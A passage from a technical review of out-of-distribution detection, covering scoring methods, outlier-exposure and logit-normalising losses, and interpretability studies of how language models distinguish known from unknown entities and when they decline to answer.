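On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ comes closest to being the best score across models, with the lowest FPR95 on 30 of 44. A normalised version of the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the average of all classes, was best on six others. Average FPR95 over all the models was 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, 41.9% for ViM, 52.7% for MSP and 90.7% for ASH. ASH's poor result on these mostly newer networks agrees with the reversed ordering that Hassan and colleagues found on Swin-B. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++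 had the lowest average over eight networks, though it was not the best on every network.

Mondal and colleagues report that their reshaping rule was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every combination of dataset and architecture they tested, though it did not always rank first.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether one could predict which scores will suit a given network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs grew less familiar. In fine-tuned transformers, scores that measure the part of a feature vector outside the main directions usually did best. The researchers then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of scores from eight measurements of neural collapse. They fitted it to VGG-13 networks and applied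 it to ResNet-18s without using any OOD data for the ResNet-18s. Compared with always using the strongest single score, it cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. They judged each shortlist by its best member, so a user would still have to choose a score from the list.

Near OOD inputs remain much harder to detect than far ones. Zöngür and colleagues tested several scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. AUROC on near and far sets was 76.0% and 85.2% for MSP, 72.1% and 92.7% for ViM, and 79.6% and 96.5% for ASH. ActSub combined with SCALE reached 84.2% and 97.0%, but still accepted 52.6% of near OOD inputs at the 95% threshold, compared with 14.3% of far ones. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark's designers grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty. Results can also vary widely for a single score on one modern network. On ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++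 had an FPR95 of 1.3% for iNaturalist, 22.4% for NINCO and 46.9% for SSB-hard.

### Pretraining and intermediate layers

ConvNeXtV2-B owes part of its good results to pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which is larger and has about 21,000 classes. Pretraining lowered the average FPR95 over the five OOD datasets from 37.5% to 21.0% for Mahalanobis++ and from 58.8% to 36.5% for MSP. It also helped both scores on SwinV2-B and on DeiT3-B, another transformer. However, SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21k, so a pretrained network may already have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

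Seleznova and colleagues compared a network trained only on ImageNet with one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, measuring AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets. They found that the benefit of pretraining depends on the type of score. The DICE score uses only the output weights that contribute most to the logits.

| Score | ImageNet only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| Energy | 83.9 | 67.6 |
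| DICE | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 74.7 |
| GradPCA | 90.2 | 82.1 |

With the pretrained network, the two distance scores improved and the logit-based scores got worse. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregular responses that some detectors rely on. Müller and Hein's results show that logit-based scores do not always get worse. The pretrained network also had 101 layers instead of 50, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network again improved the distance scores, while the energy score changed little.

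Almost all these scores use only the last feature layer or the logits. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier layers of seven kinds of pretrained image network. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one, but averaging the scores of several layers sometimes helped a lot.

The largest gains were with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. The method makes this comparison at several layers, always including the last, and averages the resulting confidence scores. It chooses the layers without OOD data, by finding the combination whose scores on familiar images are most concentrated. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, this lowered average FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP. For a version that divides the picture into smaller patches, the average fell from 42.3%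 to 30.7%, but the figure for SUN, a set of scene photographs, rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

Transformers trained with class labels gained almost nothing from averaging across layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that these models' early layers gave nearly uniform class probabilities and that their layers were more alike than CLIP's. CLIP's more varied layers still often agreed on the predicted class, so averaging them added information without much contradiction.

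### Why pulling features towards classes need not help

If familiar features lie near class averages, it seems natural to move every feature vector towards the nearest class before scoring it. But AUROC depends only on the order of ID and OOD scores. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that, when no scores are tied, any modification changes AUROC by exactly

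$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{corrected pair}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled pair})$$

A corrected pair is an ID input and an OOD input that the change moves from the wrong order to the right one. A spoiled pair is one that the change moves from the right order to the wrong one. The example below starts with the scores used earlier to introduce AUROC, and every score rises.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
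| ID scores | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.84, 0.57 |
| OOD scores | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.61, 0.58, 0.41 |
| Gap between averages | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 81% | 75% |

The ID scores rise more on average, yet AUROC falls, because the OOD input at 0.50 overtakes the ID input at 0.55.

For a very small change, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch places. Suppose the score changes from $s_0(x)$ to $s_0(x) + \eta\,r(x)$. Let $M$ be the difference between the original scores of a random ID input and a random OOD input, and $U$ the difference between their values of $r$. If these quantities have well-behaved probability densities,

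$$\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}\bigg|_{\eta=0} = p_M(0)\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid M=0]$$

where $p_M(0)$ is the density of tied pairs. A larger change can also reorder pairs that were further apart, and then only the count of corrected and spoiled pairs applies.

To test the idea, Wang and Xiao treated stored training features as sources of attraction and moved each test feature towards them in small steps. They chose a rule and a number of steps that raised AUROC from 71.8% to 72.9% on separate ImageNet-1K data, then applied the same settings elsewhere. AUROC fell from 89.4% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% to 83.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.1% to 87.5% on ImageNet-200, with a drop in all nine runs. The class that attracted the feature most strongly stayed the same along each of the 20,205 paths they examined, so the loss did not come from features drifting to another class.

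In a separate experiment, researchers moved features slightly away from the class averages. The mean change among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The mean over all pairs had the wrong sign on all three other datasets. These results support the local theory, but the changes averaged at most about 0.2 percentage points for any dataset and network, too small to offer a better detector.

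Wang and Xiao also prove that if a modification reverses the order of any two inputs, it lowers AUROC for some choice of ID and OOD distributions. Such a modification therefore can't improve detection in every case, although it may still help on the data a user encounters.

### The invisible gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that unfamiliar marks on an image were easier to detect when their colour resembled that of the object the network had learned to examine. This is an exception to researchers' usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect as they look more like familiar ones. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes by players in white failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

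In the main test, networks learned to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The researchers then tested photographs that contained ink or charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Failing to detect the other colours could matter to patients, because purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

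To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. Most scores still detected lesion-coloured charts better than charts in other colours.

A test on chest X-rays linked the effect to what the network had learned. The networks were trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the unfamiliar mark was a square covering 1% of the image. As the square changed from bright to dark, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by an average of 6.3%. When the researchers trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square changed from dark to bright.

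Of the 40 detection methods, those that use hidden features showed the strongest effect. On the real skin images, their AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for marks of a dissimilar colour than for marks of a similar one, compared with a 1.5-point drop for methods that use the output or the last feature layer. Methods with higher AUROC tended to lose slightly more, so a smaller drop doesn't mean that a group of methods is better overall. In photographs of metal nuts with ink marks, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 71.0% for similar colours and 36.9% for dissimilar ones, but that test had only 16 unfamiliar images.

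The likely cause is that some of these scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, give little weight to the feature directions in which the training features vary most. In a network trained on skin lesions, the directions that distinguished similar from dissimilar ink colours tended to be of this kind, so a large change of colour adds little to the Mahalanobis distance.

Randomly varying the colours of training images did not reliably fix the problem. Strong variation lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points, and for ReAct it reversed the effect, making marks of similar colour harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues got better results by deleting the five directions most sensitive to colour, which they identified from images with colour charts. This also narrowed the gap for ink marks with several feature-based scores. But finding these directions required unfamiliar images sorted by colour,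 which a user would have only for marks someone had already noticed.

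## Training with outliers or a changed loss

The scores described so far measure whatever separation ordinary training produces. Researchers can also train networks specifically to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Some add outliers, inputs from outside the training classes, and train the network to produce a chosen response to them. Others use only familiar data but change the loss.

### Uniform predictions on outliers

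Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a loss term that pushes the predictions for outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the idea with large collections of real images and text, and called it outlier exposure. For a familiar input $x$ with label $y$, an outlier $x'$ and $k$ classes, the loss is

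$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i(x')$$

averaged over both kinds of input. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images.

Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_n e^{z_n}$, the outlier term without its weight equals

$$\log\sum_n e^{z_n} - \frac1k\sum_i z_i$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to $z_i$ is the softmax probability $p_i$, so the whole derivative is

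$$p_i - \frac1k$$

Gradient descent lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above $1/k$ and raises those of classes with probabilities below $1/k$. The gradient with respect to the logits is zero only when all the probabilities are equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained CIFAR classifiers this way for ten epochs and text classifiers for two, then tested them on datasets that they had not used as outliers. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, it rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

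### A margin between energies

Outlier exposure controls only the differences between logits. An outlier with the logits 12, 12 and 12 meets the target as well as one with 0, 0 and 0, although its MaxLogit and energy are much higher. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore trained the energy directly. With $E(x)$ for the energy score, their extra loss is

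$$\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{in}} - E(x)\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; E(x') - m_{\text{out}}\big)^2$$

If $m_{\text{in}}$ is 20 and $m_{\text{out}}$ is 5, a familiar input with energy 17 adds a penalty of 9, and an outlier with energy 7 adds 4. Inputs on the correct side of their margin add nothing. For an outlier above its margin, the derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $2(E - m_{\text{out}})\,p_i$, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers every logit.

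Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a wide residual network for ten epochs using either energy margins or outlier exposure. For CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 on six OOD sets was 3.3% with energy margins and 8.5% with outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100, it was 47.6% with energy margins and 58.1% with outlier exposure. They used the energy score for their own method and MSP for outlier exposure, so the methods compared differ in both loss and score.

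### Class features in the outliers

Both losses train the network to suppress any evidence for a class in an outlier. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) object in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that outliers often contain real class features. A picture of a tractor shows wheels, for example, and a network that has learned wheels as a feature of cars should respond to them a little. They extend the multi-view model by describing outliers as weak class features plus noise. In their view, outlier exposure mistakenly trains the network to give the same score to a class with some support in the image and a class with none.

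Their loss replaces the uniform target with the network's own probabilities, capped at $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \min(p_i, \varepsilon)$$

Training treats the $q_i$ as fixed labels at each step. The derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i\sum_n q_n - q_i$$

For a class below the cap, $q_i = p_i$, and the derivative becomes $-p_i\,(1-\sum_n q_n)$. Its logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the logits of classes with near-zero probability hardly change.

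An outlier with the logits 2, 1 and 0 has the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Capping these at 1/3 gives the soft labels 0.333, 0.245 and 0.090, which add up to 0.668. The derivative for the first class is 0.665 × 0.668 − 0.333 = 0.111. The table shows one step of size 1 directly on the logits.

| Class | Logit before | Derivative, outlier exposure | Logit after | Derivative, capped labels | Logit after |
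|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.332 | 1.668 | 0.111 | 1.889 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.089 | 1.089 | −0.081 | 1.081 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.243 | 0.243 | −0.030 | 0.030 |

Outlier exposure raises class 3 the most, because that class has the least support. The capped loss raises class 3 about an eighth as much as outlier exposure does and lowers class 1 a third as much.

The two losses can still have the same target. The capped loss stops changing the prediction once no class probability exceeds the cap. For CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues set the cap at 0.1, and ten probabilities can all stay at or below 0.1 only if they are equal. The target is therefore still a uniform prediction, though the network approaches it differently. For CIFAR-100 the cap was 0.02, twice the uniform probability, so the prediction can remain uneven.

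### The experiment on CIFAR

Lei and colleagues trained 40-layer wide residual networks (Wide ResNet-40-2) using 300,000 web images as outliers. They tested the networks on six OOD sets and averaged the results over five runs. Some networks also learned by distillation from an ensemble of ten others. In the multi-view model, this distillation supplies the class features that a single network misses. The table gives FPR95 for MaxLogit in percent.

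| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 41.7 | 38.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.1 | 3.6 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Capped labels | 3.3 | 3.3 | 43.0 | 36.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply training with outliers. On CIFAR-100, the capped loss without distillation beats outlier exposure by 3.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the outlier exposure runs (3.5 points), and the AUROCs are nearly identical (90.7% and 90.6%).

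The result with distillation is larger but harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues say the fall in FPR95 from 43.0% to 36.6% supports their theory that a network separates inputs better when it has learned all the class features. Yet distillation did not help outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. The advantage of the capped loss also disappeared when they introduced the outliers only in the second half of training, with the distilled networks reaching FPR95s of 42.6% with capped labels and 42.7% with outlier exposure.

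In another test they set the soft labels of all classes below the cap to zero, and FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.0% to 54.1%. They conclude that the small labels carry useful information. But if only one class exceeds the cap, this version trains the network to predict that class, so FPR95 would probably have risen even if the small labels carried no useful information.

### Familiar images among the outliers

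The capped loss helps most clearly when some supposed outliers are actually familiar. Suppose the network correctly gives such an image the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Outlier exposure pushes the top logit down with a derivative of 0.637. With a cap of 1/3, the derivative is only 0.019.

To test this, Lei and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 and mixed images from the other half into outliers from CIFAR-100. The table shows the results without distillation, in percent.

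| Familiar images among the outliers | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, capped labels | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, capped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 18.1 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| 30 | 37.7 | 20.7 | 89.0 | 91.2 |

When half the outliers were familiar, the gap in FPR95 reached 19.6 points. WOODS, a method designed for contaminated outliers, did about as well as the capped loss without distillation but much worse with it.

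A practical problem is that outlier sets can contain images of the familiar classes. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that still contained other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after they removed the CIFAR images. Lei and colleagues' outliers come from the same collection.

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted confidence to stay low on each outlier and on every slightly altered version of it. For each layer, they computed the lowest and highest values that any alteration within a set limit could produce, and trained the network to lower the resulting upper bound on confidence. Doing this for every outlier also lowered confidence on many familiar images, so they lowered the bound only for the easier outliers in each batch and, for the rest, lowered confidence on just the unaltered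 image. The resulting CIFAR-10 network is guaranteed to give no class more than 22.7% confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Which outliers help with other unfamiliar inputs

A network can achieve a low outlier loss by learning to recognise only the outliers it was trained on. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as the only outliers, the share of house numbers accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 86.3% to 0.2%. But the share accepted rose from 86.4% to 90.1% for TinyImageNet pictures and from 86.0% to 89.5% for LSUN scene photographs.

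With the datasets reversed, training an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers cut the share of TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures it accepted from about half to practically none. A network probably has to learn what house numbers look like in order to reject varied photographs, but it can reject house numbers without learning much about birds or trucks.

Experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the variety of outliers matters. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to classes from CIFAR-100, the AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better) was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with 30. More classes added little. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the full collection. Familiar images with added noise did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative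 network raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

The outliers need not resemble the inputs that the network later has to reject. Using natural photographs as outliers made an SVHN classifier better at detecting emojis. However, it can help if the outliers resemble the familiar data. In the text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the training text removed superficial cues and significantly improved detection.

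### Losses that need no outliers

Training with cross-entropy pushes a network to keep increasing its logits even after it classifies an example correctly. If the first class is correct, doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average length of the logit vector grew during training on CIFAR-10, both for familiar pictures and for unfamiliar SVHN house numbers.

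Their loss, LogitNorm, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector $z$ before applying softmax:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

The two sets of logits above now have the same loss, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the logit vector's direction. The constant $\tau$ has to be small, because the loss can't fall below $\log(1+(k-1)e^{-2/\tau})$. With ten classes ($k = 10$), this limit is 0.80 for $\tau = 1$ and practically zero for $\tau = 0.04$, the value used for CIFAR-10.

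At test time, Wei and colleagues compute MSP from the original logits. The average length of these logit vectors was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 and 10.9 for SVHN after ordinary training, but 1.48 and 0.49 after LogitNorm. With ten classes, the highest probability any class can get is about 16% from a logit vector of length 0.49 and 35% from one of length 1.48. LogitNorm reduced average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 49.5% to 15.7% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for those trained on CIFAR-100.

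Small logits alone do not have this effect. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on logit vector length to the ordinary loss, the lengths were 1.90 and 1.74, and FPR95 for CIFAR-10 rose to 57.6%. The penalty shortened all vectors about equally. With normalisation, the vectors' original lengths can still differ, much as they can for the normalised features of Haas and colleagues.

LogitNorm has a side effect, however. Ding and colleagues found that it left the features of CIFAR-10 pictures with almost no variation in many directions, so scores that depend on those directions lose information. They also argue that dividing by the logit length, which is roughly proportional to the feature norm, encourages features to gather near the origin. Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class $c$ and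 the other classes:

$$D = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\ne c}\frac{z_c - z_i}{\lVert w_c - w_i\rVert}$$

If every difference between weight vectors has length 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give distances of 0.5 and 1. Dividing the logits by the average distance, 0.75, gives scaled logits of 2.67, 1.33 and 0. The method has no constant to tune.

Ding and colleagues note that the feature norm is zero only at the origin, while $D$ is zero on a 503-dimensional set in a 512-unit layer with ten classes. This gives features room to spread out, but it does not prove that gradient descent spreads them out. The measured features did vary more evenly across directions than with LogitNorm. The table gives the AUROC of MSP in percent.

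| Familiar data | Near or far OOD | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

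Both losses consistently help with far OOD data, but they clearly help with near OOD data only on CIFAR-10. On SSB-hard, ordinary cross-entropy did better than either of them. Wei, Liu, Lei and their colleagues used six OOD sets of scenes, textures and house numbers, so averages over those sets would hardly show the weakness on near OOD data.

### The cost on familiar inputs

In Lei and colleagues' main experiment, outlier exposure and the capped loss changed accuracy by less than one percentage point without distillation. On CIFAR-100 with distillation, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.0% with outlier exposure and to 76.3% with capped labels. Including familiar images among the outliers reduced accuracy further. When they made up half, accuracy on CIFAR-10 without distillation fell from 91.4% to 88.0% with outlier exposure and to 90.8% with capped labels.

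How much energy margins reduce accuracy depends on how they are added to training. When Liu and colleagues used them in a brief fine-tuning stage, the error rate on CIFAR-100 rose only from 24.0% to 24.6%. When Lei and colleagues used them from the start of training, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 62.1%, and FPR95 was 52.4%, worse than with outlier exposure. When they added the margins halfway through training, accuracy was 70.3%.

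Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm caused almost no loss of accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.5% to 76.1% after 200 epochs of training, while ELogitNorm reached 77.4%.

Users may also rely on a classifier's confidence to spot its mistakes on familiar inputs, and outlier exposure can make those mistakes harder to spot. Accuracy does not measure this effect. Lei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified CIFAR-100 pictures, then measured the share of misclassified pictures it also accepted. For distilled networks, that share was 64.1% without outliers, 71.3% with outlier exposure and 64.6% with capped labels.

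## Familiar and unfamiliar names in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In pretraining, gradient descent fits the model to a very large body of text using the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier, with tokens in place of classes. The pretraining text does not label names as familiar or unfamiliar. Developers then usually fine-tune the resulting base model on example conversations to make a chat model, which answers questions and sometimes declines to.

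Unlike unfamiliar pictures, unfamiliar names usually consist of familiar parts. For example, "Wilson Brown", the name of a made-up basketball player, combines two common words, so a network must combine information from both to recognise the name as new.

### When answers about unseen people become confident

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) follows this through training in small language models trained from scratch on invented biographies, with data adapted from a separate study by Allen-Zhu and Li. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The standard run used 64,000 people and 16,000 training steps. Each test sentence used wording that the model had not seen for that person.

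The researchers compared the loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach using only the frequency of each attribute value. This is the loss of Kang and colleagues' optimal constant solution, computed separately for each attribute. With 100 equally common birthplaces, the baseline would be $\log 100 \approx 4.61$.

Training had three phases. First, the loss fell quickly to the baseline as the model learned the general frequencies. The loss then stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to link individuals to their attributes.

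During the plateau, the model was learning its attention patterns. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. It has to connect a birthplace to the name earlier in the sentence before an error in predicting the birthplace can efficiently change how the network processes the name. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

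They also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above the baseline, which means the model had become confident about wrong answers. For example, a model that gives one arbitrary birthplace out of 100 a probability of 50%, and divides the rest evenly, has an average loss of about 5.24, compared with about 4.61 for a model that ignores the name and gives every birthplace the same probability.

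Outputs for unseen people therefore moved away from the optimal constant, whereas Kang and colleagues had found that outputs for unfamiliar inputs tend to move towards it. The model still separated familiar from unfamiliar names to some extent, since it was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) also reports that models trained on synthetic graphs start giving false answers while the training loss is still falling.

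Zucchet and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that storing more people in a memory of fixed size brings the internal representations of their names closer together. An unseen name would then be harder to distinguish from a stored one, and the model would be more likely to answer with another person's attributes.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Large pretrained models contain more specific signals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two Google models, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a feature vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

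$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry, with its direction $d_j$ and strength $a_j$, is a latent.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent they then compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

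$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for known names and −0.75 for unknown names. To find general signals, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the latents for which it was highest, excluding any that were often active on random text.

The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The separation is far from perfect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measured AUROCs of 87.4% for the known-entity latent and 74.5% for the unknown-entity latent on 800 held-out names.

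Ferrando and colleagues then added a large multiple of each direction to the features of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question, while adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly fewer than usual. When they altered the weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far fewer questions. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

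Part of the effect seems to come from attention. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that retrieve facts about names attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, so the model retrieved less information about them.

These directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, but they changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

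### How the signals develop in pretraining

Studies of pretraining checkpoints roughly indicate when such signals could arise. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a model's features after about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Early features mostly detected word endings and other simple patterns, while later ones included a detector for multi-word names. About 77% of that detector's measured effect came from the last checkpoint. However, a model could detect that a phrase is a name without recognising the name.

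*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested how language models compare pairs of entities at successive training checkpoints. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever entity had appeared more often in the data, and they began using the relevant facts only later. The study measured answers rather than known-entity features, so it does not show when those features appear.

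*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links the popularity scores an OLMo model gives to entities to how often those entities occur in its public training data. *LMEnt* (2025) provides small models with checkpoints every 1,000 steps and training data annotated with mentions of more than 7 million entities. Researchers could use it to test more directly whether a recognition signal strengthens with each mention of a name.

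### What fine-tuning attaches

A base model has little reason to decline a question, since a plausible guess is often the best continuation of a text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays with "pickleball". When asked the same question in chat format, the model apologised and said it could not find such a person.

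Researchers who traced the second response found that refusal seems to be the default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the prompt about Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

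This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The account is incomplete because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the other interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

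Fine-tuning may also add new features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found latents specific to the chat version. One was active when the model lacked access to information, and others were active when the user's message contained false information or left something out.

A language model that can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones does not automatically refuse questions about the unfamiliar ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that simple classifiers trained on internal activations could separate real from invented names in every model family tested, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions without special treatment. Moving its features along a single familiarity direction raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%,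 and moving them in the opposite direction lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction perfectly separated real from invented names, but it did not produce refusals and even pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model's late layers mostly predicted a repeat of the name's first syllable. Removing the detection direction left this prediction almost unchanged, so the output hardly depended on the information in the features that the name was invented.

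### Strong steering and ordinary activity

Making a model decline to answer by amplifying a feature shows that the feature can affect refusals, but not that it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the feature vectors, far outside the usual range. Che and Li reproduced the effect on Gemma 2 2B, where steering made the model decline 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But when they set the unknown-entity latent on the name's last token to a high value within its natural range, the refusal rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. A value far above that range raised it by 12 points.

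They then swapped the latent's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. "Installing" copies the value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question, and "removing" does the reverse. If the latent fully explained the difference in refusals, each swap would account for all of it. In Gemma, the difference was 27.7 percentage points, and installing the unknown-entity latent accounted for 12% of it, or about 3.4 points.

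The table shows the share of the difference that each exchange accounted for. The "average difference" is the direction from the average features of known names to those of unknown names. This direction can combine many latents.

| What the researchers exchanged | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 |
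| Llama, average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 |

No single latent had an effect clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects, but in opposite ways. In Llama, installing the direction almost reproduced the refusals, but removing it changed little, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information.

Another test used entities that have both a common and a rare name, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole feature vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The middle layers clearly contain information that the model uses to retrieve facts, but the published latents seem to indicate this information better than they carry it.

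### Familiar names and wrong answers

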